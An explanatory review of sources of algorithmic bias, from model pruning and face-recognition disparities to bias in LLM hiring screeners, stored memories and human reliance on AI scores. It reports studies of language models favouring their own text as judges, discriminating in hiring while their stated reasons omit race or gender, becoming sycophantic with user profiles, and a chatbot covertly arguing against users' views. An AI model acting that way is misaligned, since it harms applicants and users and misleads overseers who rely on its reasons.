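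Developers often make bias worse when they shrink a finished model so that it runs faster or fits on a phone. One method, pruning, deletes the connections that seem to matter least. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker and colleagues found that pruning barely changed overall accuracy but made models much worse on a small subset of images. It also disproportionately harmed performance on features that were uncommon in the data. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* explains that a model with limited capacity keeps information about the most frequent features. In a hypothetical case where pruning raised the error rate from 2 to 2.1 percent for 95 percent of users and from 10 to 20 percent for the rest, overall accuracy would fall only from 97.6 to 97 percent, which many teams would accept in exchange for a much smaller model.

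Protecting privacy can have a similar effect. In differentially private training, developers limit how much any one person's record can change the model, and add random noise to hide the record's remaining influence. Unusual records would usually change the model most, so the limit affects them most. If only a few records describe a group, limiting each one also limits what the model can learn about the group. Suresh and Guttag cite a 2019 study by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, which found that models trained this way performed worse on underrepresented data than models trained in the ordinary way.

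In *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias Is a Data Problem"* (2021), Hooker argues from results like these that models don't merely reflect bias in their data. These groups suffer partly because they are rare in the data, but a pruned model and its unpruned original learned from the same data, so the pruned model's extra errors must come from the pruning. A team can measure those errors by testing both versions on each group before it releases the smaller one.

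### Biased estimates that are usually closer

Some training choices deliberately introduce a statistical bias. Suppose a company wants to estimate what share of applicants at a small branch would do the job well, but has reliable evidence on only five of them. The true share is 30 percent at the branch and 20 percent across the whole company. The share among the five is an unbiased estimate, since it would average 30 percent over many samples, but in any one sample it is typically off by about 20 percentage points. If the company instead takes the midpoint between that share and the company-wide 20 percent, the estimate is biased, since it would average 25 percent. But its typical error falls to about 11 points, because it varies half as much from sample to sample.

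Danks and London give this as a good reason to use a statistically biased estimator. They add that many learning algorithms have settings for smoothing or regularisation, which make a model less sensitive to odd or noisy examples and bias it in the same sense. They also mention an autonomous weapon with a module that stops it firing near a protected historical site. The module is designed to bias the weapon's decisions away from military success.

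Such a bias can still be unfair. If 60 percent of the branch's applicants were suitable, the midpoint would average only 40 percent, and its typical error would be slightly larger than that of the unbiased estimate. Methods like this usually pull the estimates for small groups most strongly towards the overall average, because those groups have the least data. An exceptional small group will therefore look more ordinary than it is, and the developer needs to check whether this harms its members.

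### Gender Shades and the earlier benchmarks

Evaluation bias occurs when the tests do not match the people or uses a system serves, so bias goes unnoticed or is even rewarded. The best-known example comes from *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that classify a face as male or female. They collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and sorted them by sex and skin type, using a scale developed by dermatologists. The table shows how often each company's program was wrong.

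| Program | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The pattern held among the South African members alone, so differences between countries' official photographs probably do not explain it.

Existing benchmarks gave companies little reason to notice errors on darker-skinned women, who made up 7.4 percent of the images in Adience and 4.4 percent in IJB-A, two common benchmarks. A program that misclassified a third of the darker-skinned women in IJB-A and nobody else would have scored 98.5 percent. Suresh and Guttag think that a shortage of such faces in the training data probably caused the errors, but the benchmarks failed to reveal or penalise them. An unrepresentative benchmark can do more damage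 than an unrepresentative training set, because many developers choose between models by their scores on the same few benchmarks.

A follow-up study, *Actionable Auditing* (2019), supports the idea that tests influence what companies build. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested newer versions of the three programs and found that the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5 percent for Microsoft, 4.1 percent for Face++ and 17 percent for IBM. Programs from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not examined, had error rates of about 31 and 23 percent for the same group. Improvement across the whole industry would not easily explain this difference, although the comparison was not an experiment.

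### Face recognition now

Face recognition is a different task from the one studied in *Gender Shades*, though the paper is often cited as evidence about it. A recognition system decides whether two photographs show the same person by scoring their similarity and declaring a match if the score reaches a threshold. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, tests these systems regularly. In 2019 it found that false positive rates, or how often systems matched photographs of different people, often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. False negative rates, or how often systems failed to match two photographs of the same person, usually varied by a factor of less than three.

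The leading systems have since become very accurate, but large gaps remain. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reported in September that differences between groups had persisted in NIST's latest results for one-to-one matching, which compares two photographs. Earlier in the year, *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) reported that one algorithm from 2023 falsely matched about 1 in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35, 1 in 200 pairs of Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65.

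Even low false match rates matter when a system searches a large database, because every search involves many comparisons. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (updated in December 2025) gives an example with a database of 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The system falsely matches two women once in 100,000 comparisons and two men once in 10 million, and never matches a woman with a man. A search for a woman who isn't in the database will produce an average of 20,000 / 100,000, or 0.2, false matches, and a search for a man who isn't in it will produce 80,000 / 10,000,000, or 0.008. A thousand such searches for each sex will produce about 200 false matches for women and 8 for men, although most of the people in the database are men.

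When NIST searched photographs from border crossings, one algorithm's false positive rate was about 200 times higher for East Asian women than for Eastern European women. The database held more than three times as many East Asian women, which created more chances for a false match, but that accounts for only a small part of the gap. With another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women. NIST reports that false positives are currently more common for Asian and African faces, for women, and for the old and the very young, with exceptions. Some developers have reduced the differences since 2019, so a buyer should check the results for the particular algorithm.

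False negatives and false positives have different causes. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, false negatives depend heavily on the photograph. Poor lighting can underexpose dark skin, and a camera not adjusted for height can photograph a tall person at a bad angle. False positives differ between groups even in excellent portraits. NIST says this is because developers did not train the algorithms on diverse faces or to equalise false positive rates. Grother notes that some Chinese algorithms rarely confuse Chinese faces, which fits this explanation.

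An operator can respond by setting the threshold based on the group with the most false matches, as NIST recommends. That protects the group from false matches, but the system will then miss more true matches in every group. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the use. When a stadium checks faces against a watchlist, nearly everyone scanned is a bystander, and a false match could get one of them thrown out or detained. At an aircraft gate, nearly everyone is a genuine passenger, so misses are more common, and a passenger the system misses can usually just show a paper boarding pass to a member of staff.

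### What averages hide

Breaking results down by one characteristic at a time may not reveal bias. Suppose a screener wrongly rejects 5 percent of suitable younger men and older women, but 15 percent of suitable older men and younger women. If the four groups are equal in size, the rate is 10 percent for men, women, the young and the old, so a company that checked sex and age separately would find no difference.

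Face recognition shows a similar pattern, which a single figure for each sex would conceal. Grother reports that men are generally easier to recognise than women, but that the reverse is true in their teens. In a test on people first photographed as young teenagers and again ten years later, an algorithm from Clearview AI missed 22.3 percent of the males and 15.5 percent of the females.

Suresh and Guttag recommend reporting several measures for each subgroup, with confidence intervals, and using overall averages that give every group equal weight. The intervals matter because subgroups quickly become small as the data is divided. If a screener makes no mistakes on 30 suitable older women, its true error rate for that group could still be nearly 10 percent. Subgroup measures also don't help find a bias that nobody suspects, because somebody has to choose which subgroups to check.

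### Judges that favour their own output

A language model that grades job applications or models' answers may prefer text it wrote itself. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that models could often distinguish their own summaries from those written by people or other models. When further training made a model better at this, its preference for its own summaries grew.

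A model's preference for its own answers is not necessarily a bias, since those answers may be better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, distinguished bias from correct judgement by using problems with known answers, such as mathematics. Stronger models were often right to prefer their own answers. But models also tended to favour their own answers when those were wrong. Reasoning at length before judging reduced this tendency.

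A model's preference for its own writing is harder to detect in hiring, because résumés have no answer key. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had language models choose between human-written résumés and model-written versions, controlling for content quality. The models consistently preferred their own versions. In simulations of hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who had used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 percent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who had written their own résumés. Simple measures aimed at the models' ability to recognise their own writing cut the bias by more than half. In real hiring, recruiters might overrule some of the models' choices.

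A self-preference can also create a gap between groups. Suppose equally qualified men and women apply, and using the employer's model raises an applicant's chance of being shortlisted from 20 to 30 percent. If 60 percent of the men and 40 percent of the women use it, the screener will shortlist 26 percent of men and 24 percent of women, even if applicants' sex is hidden.

Using a judge model from a different developer removes the most direct form of self-preference, though models trained on similar text may favor similar writing. A company can test its résumé screener for this bias by having several models rewrite the same few hundred real résumés without changing the facts, then checking whether scores rise most for the versions written by the screener's own model.

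## Bias from a new setting or new instructions

New biases can appear after a screener's release if an employer uses it for different jobs or changes what it tells the model.

Friedman and Nissenbaum call a bias emergent if it arises when people use a finished system, usually because the users, or society's knowledge or values, have changed. *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* describes a narrower kind, transfer context bias, which comes from using a system outside the setting its makers intended. The residency match's treatment of married couples was an emergent bias but not a transfer context bias, because the students changed while the match was still used for the same purpose.

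### The airline reservation systems

In the 1980s, two systems dominated flight booking by US travel agents: Sabre, which belonged to American Airlines, and Apollo, which belonged to United. When an agent entered a customer's journey, the system ranked the possible flights, putting non-stop, direct and quick ones first. It also ranked journeys higher if a single airline flew every leg. Other airlines complained to the US Justice Department that the systems were biased.

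Friedman and Nissenbaum describe a traveller flying from Phoenix to London with a change of planes in New York. American Airlines could carry the traveller the whole way, but anyone who wanted to cross the Atlantic with British Airways had to reach New York on another airline. Although both journeys involved one change in the same city, the systems ranked the one with British Airways lower.

A slightly lower rank could be very costly. Each screen showed two to five options, and travel agents made 90 percent of their bookings from the first screen. Suppose a screen held four options and American had four itineraries on the route. A British Airways journey that was just as quick would come fifth, on the second screen, where it would compete with all the remaining options for 10 percent of the bookings. (The 90 percent figure overstates the effect of rank alone, because the first screen also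 tended to show the most convenient flights.)

Sabre and Apollo may have had this bias from the start, since their owners gained from it. To show how the same rule could become unfair later, Friedman and Nissenbaum imagine a system built for airlines that all fly within the United States. The rule helps one airline on some routes and its rivals on others, so it puts no airline at a systematic disadvantage. Then international airlines join, and although the code has not changed, the rule counts against them on almost every journey that begins with a domestic flight, because they fly few or no routes inside the country. A rule that counted changes of plane instead of changes of airline would have worked in both settings.

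### The nationality program

In the same decade, researchers in London turned the British Nationality Act of 1981 into a program that works out whether someone is a British citizen. Under the Act, an unmarried British mother could pass her citizenship to her child, but an unmarried British father could not. The program copied this rule, so the bias entered when the program was built.

Friedman and Nissenbaum also identified two emergent biases in the program. People with a detailed knowledge of immigration law had written it, but its likely users were advisers with less training, some of them in countries where British lawyers were hard to find. Some of its questions took legal expertise to answer, and it did not mention other laws that might help an applicant. Even if the program applied the Act correctly, a less expert adviser who got a "no" might tell the client to give up, while an expert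 would know which other laws to check.

The program also had no way to take in new court decisions. If judges began to interpret the Act as covering another group of people, the program would still classify members of that group as non-citizens. Fixing this would require updating the program, whereas better guidance for advisers might fix the other problem.

### Asking what use was intended

Danks and London give the example of moving a healthcare system from a research hospital to a rural clinic. To see what could go wrong, suppose (with invented numbers) that in both places a model flags 80 percent of patients with a serious infection and 10 percent of those without one.

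| | Research hospital | Rural clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the infection | 400 of 1,000 | 50 of 1,000 |
| Correct flags | 320 | 40 |
| False flags | 60 | 95 |
| Precision | 84% | 30% |

If the model gives a flagged patient an 84 percent chance of infection, that figure is right at the hospital but far too high at the clinic. Danks and London add that the system might also allocate care badly by treating the clinic as if it had the hospital's resources.

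As with the self-driving car in Britain, this is transfer context bias only if the developers never meant the model to be used in such places. If they did, the training data is biased, and the developers, rather than the clinic, are responsible for fixing it. Danks and London concede that transfer context bias is arguably the user's bias rather than the algorithm's, but they keep the category because people often blame the algorithm in such cases.

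A vendor could exploit this test by writing a narrow statement of intended use and then selling to anyone who pays, so its advertising and customer list are also evidence of what it intends. The test also works poorly for a language model, because the developer may offer it for almost any purpose.

### System prompts

A company can give a language model a new job just by rewriting its system prompt. Neumann and colleagues tested whether a model responds differently when information about who the user is comes from the system prompt instead of the user. They told six commercial models from 2024 that the user belonged to one of 50 groups, such as Christians or socialists. Each model then described every group, and a separate program scored how negative each description was.

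If the description of centrists scored 0.7 for the audience that got the harshest version and 0.2 for the audience that got the mildest, the gap for centrists was 0.5. The table shows how much larger the average gap was when the system prompt identified the user.

| Developer | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | −0.003 | 0.127 |
| Anthropic | 0.227 | 0.335 |
| Google | 0.062 | 0.197 |

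When the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accused centrists of preserving economic inequality. When the user gave the same information, the model described centrists neutrally as people who borrow ideas from the left and the right.

Position in the prompt may not explain the whole difference, because the system prompt also told the model to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity", while the user's message said only "I am" followed by the group. A model that followed that instruction would slant its answers wherever the instruction appeared. The experiment is still a fair warning to employers, since real system prompts often contain similar instructions.

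Neumann and colleagues also asked the models to rank four cases by priority in 40 scenarios, such as choosing who should receive an organ transplant. They compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which is roughly the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in reverse order, divided by the total number of pairs. In the transplant scenario, Gemini 1.5 Pro swapped the second and third patients when the system prompt, rather than the user, said that the user was Black, even though the user's race had nothing to do with which patient needed an organ. The swap reversed one of the six pairs, giving a τ of (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. The model also explained its ranking in an imitation of Black American speech.

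### Realistic hiring instructions

Many employers would add a line telling the model not to discriminate, and earlier studies found that such lines nearly eliminated race and gender bias in simple tests. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether this still held when the prompt was more like one a real employer would write. They gave models real information technology résumés, changed the names to suggest a Black or white, male or female applicant, and asked whether to offer an interview. Every prompt included one of four anti-discrimination instructions. Some also included a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates.

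Without these details, the gaps between groups were close to zero. With Meta's details, Mistral Small 24B, one of the open models, went from a gap of 2 percentage points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Asking commercial models to reason first removed the gap, but adding the top 10 percent rule brought it back. All the gaps favoured Black over white applicants and women over men, and the largest was about 12 points.

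When Karvonen and Marks deleted the phrases praising diversity from the text of Meta's careers page, the gaps stayed about the same size, so those phrases do not seem to explain the direction of the bias. The models' written reasons did not reveal the bias. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the name changed, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. Removing names would not solve the problem, because the models also favoured applicants who listed an alumni network at a historically Black college.

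Karvonen and Marks then tried to correct the models from the inside. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for texts about Black people and for texts about white people, and used the difference to find a direction, *u*, that tracks race. They did the same for gender. If *b* is the midpoint between the two groups along *u*, the correction replaces each activation *v* with

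*v′* = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*)*u*

For example, if activations for white applicants average 3 along this direction and those for Black applicants average 1, the correction sets every applicant's value to 2 and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. The correction usually cut the gaps to under 1 point and always to under 2.5, including the gaps caused by colleges. Scores on a test of general knowledge fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points, depending on the model. The method requires access to a model's activations, which an employer renting a commercial model usually does not have.

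The American tests left out detailed job descriptions, and the direction of the bias may differ elsewhere. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymised résumés written for Singapore. The languages and hobbies on the résumés still hinted at ethnicity and sex. Résumés associated with Chinese and Caucasian men did better than those associated with Malay and Indian women, so an employer in Singapore that relied on the American results would have looked for the wrong bias.

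Some reported gaps may also be noise. Suppose a researcher scores one résumé under six names, subtracts the lowest score from the highest, and compares the result with the difference between two runs under the same name. Even if names have no effect, six scores tend to spread out more than two. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) showed in *AgentFairBench* that the first figure would then average about 2.25 times the second. In an early draft, they had treated a ratio of about 2.4 as a substantial disparity. In their corrected tests of four models, the hiring differences that remained put white men's names lowest, but by less than a third of the normal variation between runs.

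### What a model knows about the user

A user's identity can also affect a model's answers. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers put short biographies before questions from two factual tests. All three models tested were less accurate when the biography described a more vulnerable user, such as someone with less education or weaker English. Models may still have the right answer available. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) found that models' internal representations of facts stayed stable when the user's identity changed, even though their answers varied. Removing identity cues from a question before the model answered it reduced the disparities by an average of 77 percent. Removing these cues is sensible for a chemistry question, but less so for a medical question where the user's age matters.

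Most people don't begin with a biography, and ordinary conversations seem to reveal less. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) took more than 34,000 real conversations and added questions such as what salary to ask for in a new job. Where recommended salaries differed significantly between groups, the gap between the two groups furthest apart averaged $360 and never exceeded $571. Recommended salaries could differ by as much as $20,000 between individual conversations.

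The topic of the conversation mattered more than the user's group. Discussing luxury travel raised the recommended salary, and discussing budgets or looking for work lowered it. Younger users were more likely to discuss looking for work, which helps explain why their recommended salaries were slightly lower. The topic acted as a partial proxy for age, even though the models were generally poor at working out who the user was. Telling a model to ignore the user's characteristics helped only with political questions. It may have failed elsewhere because a topic like job hunting doesn't look like a personal characteristic.

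### Stored profiles and memories

Many assistants now save facts about their users, so a description a user gave once can influence every later answer. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) found that adding a user profile changed the performance of 11 of 15 models on tests of emotional understanding, nearly always for the worse. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) switched profiles and memories of past conversations on and off separately. Profiles did more damage, lowering a judge's score for avoiding irrelevant personal details by about 2 points, while memories had almost no effect on that score. Both profiles and memories made models more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy.

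A hiring system that remembers a recruiter's past choices can treat them as instructions. Gharat, Agrawal and Patro (2025), in *From Personalization to Prejudice*, built an agent, a system that carries out a task in several steps, to find candidates for simulated recruiters. In one experiment, the agent reordered ten men and ten women using a summary of the recruiter's earlier choices. The researchers gave more weight to higher positions, since recruiters look at those most. Reordering raised men's share of this weighted attention from 53 to 58 percent for recruiters who had picked men before, and lowered it from 52 to 40 percent for those who had picked women.

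When the agent wrote its own search instructions, 60.5 percent of them included a gender preference. The simulated recruiters' choices partly reflected the mix of men and women in each profession, so the agent may often have treated that mix as the recruiter's preference. Deleting explicit references to gender reduced the bias but left words such as "actress" that imply gender.

*How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated 100 exchanges in which a user asked ordinary questions, some of which included a prejudiced remark. The researchers regularly measured how far apart the model's average scores for different social groups were, using the standard deviation on a scale of 0 to 100. When about 30 percent of questions included a remark, the standard deviation for DeepSeek-V3.1 with one memory system had risen by 5.65 after 80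 exchanges. If there were only two groups and they started with equal scores, they would then be about 11 points apart. The standard deviation hardly changed for GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash.

A standing instruction to stay neutral helped little. Having a second model label prejudiced memories before the first one used them cut the rise to 2.55, but only if the second model was capable enough. When a small model did the labelling, the rise was slightly larger than with no labels. Ma and colleagues also report that prejudice about one group increased bias about others in 70 percent of combinations. Random changes would increase bias in about half of the combinations, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds.

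Companies can also give the agent itself a persona. *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents* (2026) found that personas based on traits such as religion or profession reduced agents' performance by up to 26 percent on tasks where the persona was irrelevant, such as managing a database. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, 2026) collected 506 everyday decisions in which models with different personas showed significant bias. The collection includes only cases where bias appeared, so it shows how varied these decisions are but not how common the bias is.

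There is still little evidence about agents that complete a whole hiring process. Even in *AgentFairBench*, every decision came from a single request to a model rather than from an agent carrying out a real sequence of steps, as Morla and colleagues acknowledge.

### Who is responsible

Suppose an employer's personnel department adds a description of the company to a screener's instructions, and a recruiter adds a line asking for only the top 10 percent. The invented figures below are the percentage-point gaps in interview rates between two equally qualified groups.

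| | No selectivity line | Top 10 percent only |
|---|---|---|
| No company description | 1 | 1 |
| Company description | 1 | 9 |

The department and the recruiter could each test their own addition and find nothing wrong. No one can divide the blame by the size of each effect, because removing either addition narrows the gap by the same 8 points.

Real cases are harder still, because each party might not see the other's instructions. Neumann and colleagues ask whether organisations should answer only for their own additions or also for how these combine with what others add. The first option would leave nobody responsible for the 9-point gap. It seems fairer to assign responsibility according to what each party could have tested and changed.

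On that view, the employer is mainly responsible for testing the screener as its recruiters will use it, with the real job descriptions, company details and stored preferences. The model's developer can't foresee all of these, but it can say which uses it has tested and tell customers when it changes its own hidden instructions, so they can test again. A recruiter who asks for "young and energetic" applicants is responsible for that request, and so is an employer whose software passes it on unchecked. Someone who chats with an assistant about budgeting and then gets a lower figure when asking for salary advice has done nothing wrong and has no practical way to notice the difference.

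The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also bases legal duties on a system's intended purpose. A company that changes that purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk, for instance by using a general chatbot to screen job applicants, takes on the duties of a provider.

Whatever the law requires, an investigator needs to know what the model received. If the employer keeps the full instructions, the model's version and any stored profile for each decision, someone can later rerun the decision with one piece removed at a time. The developer would have to supply any parts it keeps secret.

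## Bias from reliance on outputs and from feedback

A screener's ranking affects applicants only when recruiters act on it. Recruiters may misread the scores, trust them too much, or trust them more for some applicants than for others. Their decisions then become data for the screener's next version. Bias can therefore appear or grow even if nobody changes the model, its setting or its instructions.

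### Three mistakes in using a score

Suppose the screener predicts whether applicants will stay for a year, and a recruiter reads its score as a measure of ability. The recruiter will underrate good workers who are likely to leave because of a long commute. Danks and London call this kind of misreading interpretation bias. Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, as when a recruiter admires an applicant's work sample but rejects the applicant because of a score of 0.2.

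Selective reliance means following a system's advice more closely for some groups than for others. For example, the screener might recommend rejecting 40 of 100 men and 40 of 100 equally qualified women. If recruiters then overrule 12 of the rejections of men but only 2 of the rejections of women, 72 men and 62 women get interviews, a gap that a vendor would miss by testing the screener alone.

An employer can test for each mistake separately. It can ask recruiters what a score of 0.6 means, put deliberately wrong recommendations in a practice exercise and count how many they accept, and compare how often they overrule the screener for each group.

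In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) describe an early experiment on selective reliance, which tested whether people respond to risk scores differently depending on a defendant's race. They asked people recruited online to predict defendants' behaviour before trial, and showed some of them a risk score. *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, a NeurIPS summary of a talk on this experiment and a similar one on lending, reports that participants who saw scores showed additional bias and became more averse to risk. Green and Chen concluded that researchers should judge risk scores by how they change people's decisions as well as by how well they predict.

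### Following a biased recommendation

The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) mentions a survey in which 80 percent of organisations using hiring software said they never reject an applicant without human review. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether reviewers would correct a racial bias in such software's recommendations.

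Participants had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white men, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men with equally good work histories. The fifth was plainly unqualified, which helped to disguise the purpose of the study. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to choose either both white men and one of the other two, or one white man and both of the others. The researchers analysed 1,526 such choices by 528 people.

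The recommendations were simulated. To set the moderate bias, the researchers measured how strongly three real language models preferred white candidates when ranking résumés, then used a preference of that strength either for or against white candidates. The table gives the results for well-paid jobs, such as construction manager.

| Recommendations | Share favouring white candidates | Participants who chose more white candidates |
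|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| White candidates only | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| No white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants chose evenly without advice, but reproduced the bias almost exactly when the advice was moderately biased. The table suggests that people mostly accepted obvious bias too, although Kyra Wilson, the lead author, told the university that "unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases".

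Doubting the recommendations did little to reduce their influence. Participants who called them poor were still about 45 percent less likely to favour white candidates for the well-paid jobs when the system recommended no white candidates. Some participants first took an implicit association test, a timed sorting task that employers often use in unconscious bias training. They seemed to choose about 13 percent more candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so this is weak evidence for such training.

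The experiment shows that a bias can pass through human reviewers, but it is a poor test of automation bias in the strict sense. The four main candidates were equally good, so following the advice never meant choosing a worse one, and participants with no other reason for a preference might sensibly have used it to break the tie. The result still matters because near-ties are common in real hiring. The participants were not professional recruiters, but those with hiring experience did not behave noticeably differently.

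### Biases that people learn from a system

Wilson and colleagues measured decisions that people made while they could see the recommendations. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) studied whether people's own judgements also become more biased. Their experiments involved 1,401 people.

In the first experiment, 50 people glanced at groups of 12 faces and said whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but participants answered "sad" 53 percent of the time. The researchers trained an image classifier on these answers, and it answered "sad" 65 percent of the time. Another 50 people then judged new groups of faces. For each group, they answered, saw the classifier's answer, and could then change their own. The share of "sad" among their initial answers,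 given before they saw the classifier's answer for that group, rose from 50 percent at the start to 61 percent in the final block.

People who saw other people's answers instead did not become more biased. This was partly because those answers were less biased than the classifier's, but what people were told about the source also mattered. When the researchers presented the classifier's answers as another person's, participants' share of "sad" answers reached only 55 percent.

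A second experiment asked 120 people to estimate what percentage of moving dots were heading right. One algorithm overestimated the percentage by an average of 25 points, and working with it raised people's estimates by about 2 points. An accurate algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. The two effects were about equally large relative to their starting points, but participants believed that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more.

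The researchers also used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, to make pictures of financial managers, and 85 percent of the pictures showed white men. Participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, looked briefly at some of the pictures, and then chose again. They picked the white man 32 percent of the time before seeing the pictures and 38 percent of the time afterward. In a comparison group that looked at abstract patterns instead, the figure hardly changed. Glickman and Sharot did not establish how long such effects last.

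A longer experiment on political opinions found little sign that months of everyday use shift people's judgements much further than a few minutes can. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot and had 3,160 people use it. After four ordinary weeks, one group's chatbot began to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, but only when this fit naturally into the conversation. The other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

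Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about a monthly payment, these were shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points. The main obstacle to covert persuasion was that the chatbot had few openings to bring up basic income. It mentioned the subject in about 3.4 percent of the treated group's conversations, and 40 percent of that group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to create more openings.

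Rarity does not fully explain the small effect. Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of only 0.068 standard deviations even among people the covert arguments reached. People whose conversations offered more openings were no more persuaded. A typical covert mention was also short, at 54 words, compared with 212 words on the subject in the open conversation. Users were also slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to recommend it.

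The study covered a single topic, and its participants knew they were in an experiment. It is somewhat reassuring about chatbots that rarely raise a subject, but much less so about hiring. A recruiter sees a score beside every name, so the scores have many chances to influence decisions. The chatbot also argued against opinions people already held, whereas a recruiter usually has no opinion of an applicant before reading the file.

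### When human review helps

Review can add mistakes as well as remove them. Suppose a screener decides 900 of 1,000 applications correctly. If a recruiter then checks them all, corrects 40 of the 100 mistakes, and reverses 45 of the 900 correct decisions, the number of mistakes rises from 100 to 105.

In general, let *e* be the share of the screener's decisions that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer corrects, and *d* the share of right decisions that the reviewer reverses. Review reduces the number of mistakes only if

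*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *d*

In the example, the left side is 0.040 and the right side is 0.045. If the screener improved until only 5 percent of its decisions were wrong, the same recruiter would correct 20 mistakes and introduce about 48. A reviewer therefore has to be more selective about which decisions to change as the system gets better. The employer should also do this calculation for each group, because a reviewer who catches most of the mistakes about men and few of those about women will create a gap in error rates between them while reducing the total number of mistakes.

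Reviewers are most likely to help when they have information that the model lacks. A recruiter who phones an applicant and learns that a two-year gap was military service can correct a score, but rereading the résumé beside the score gives little basis for doing so. Extra information does not always help, though. The doctors who reviewed patients chosen by the health-cost algorithm had some, but they barely changed the share of Black patients enrolled.

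Asking reviewers to write down their own judgement before they see the score would let an employer estimate *c* and *d*. It would not fully protect their judgement, because participants in Glickman and Sharot's experiment always answered first and still picked up the classifier's bias. An employer could also hide the scores for a random sample of applications and check whether reviewers treat groups differently without a score.

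The researchers' Brookings commentary on the hiring experiment, *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, argues that rules requiring a human in the loop fall short because people cannot adequately spot bias in the recommendations they receive. The experiment supports this for reviewers comparing a few similar résumés in a hurry. It also suggests that employers should correct the recommendations before people review them, since participants chose evenly when the advice was neutral.

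### Patrols that follow their own records

Decisions based on a system's outputs also shape the data it later uses. Some American police departments have used software that predicts where crime will occur, based on records of past crime. Officers patrol the places the software identifies, and the crimes they find there become new records, while crimes in districts without patrols go undiscovered.

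Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled this loop as an urn of coloured balls. The urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, red for district A and black for district B. Each day somebody draws a ball at random, puts it back and sends the city's only patrol to the matching district. If the patrol finds a crime, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. By their standard, each district's share of patrols should equal its share of crime.

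Suppose the two districts have the same crime rate, but past policing has left 60 red balls and 40 black ones in the urn. The patrol goes to A with probability 0.6 and is equally likely to find a crime in either district, so the next ball added is red with probability 0.6. On average, the urn will then hold 60.6 red balls out of 101, which is still 60 percent. The same reasoning applies to every later ball, so A's expected share stays at 60 percent, although the correct share is 50 percent.

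Any one city's share will drift before it settles. With 100 balls at the start, the share typically ends up within about 5 percentage points of 60 percent. With 6 red and 4 black, the typical drift is about 15 points, because each early ball changes the share more. In either case, no one could learn from the records that the districts are alike.

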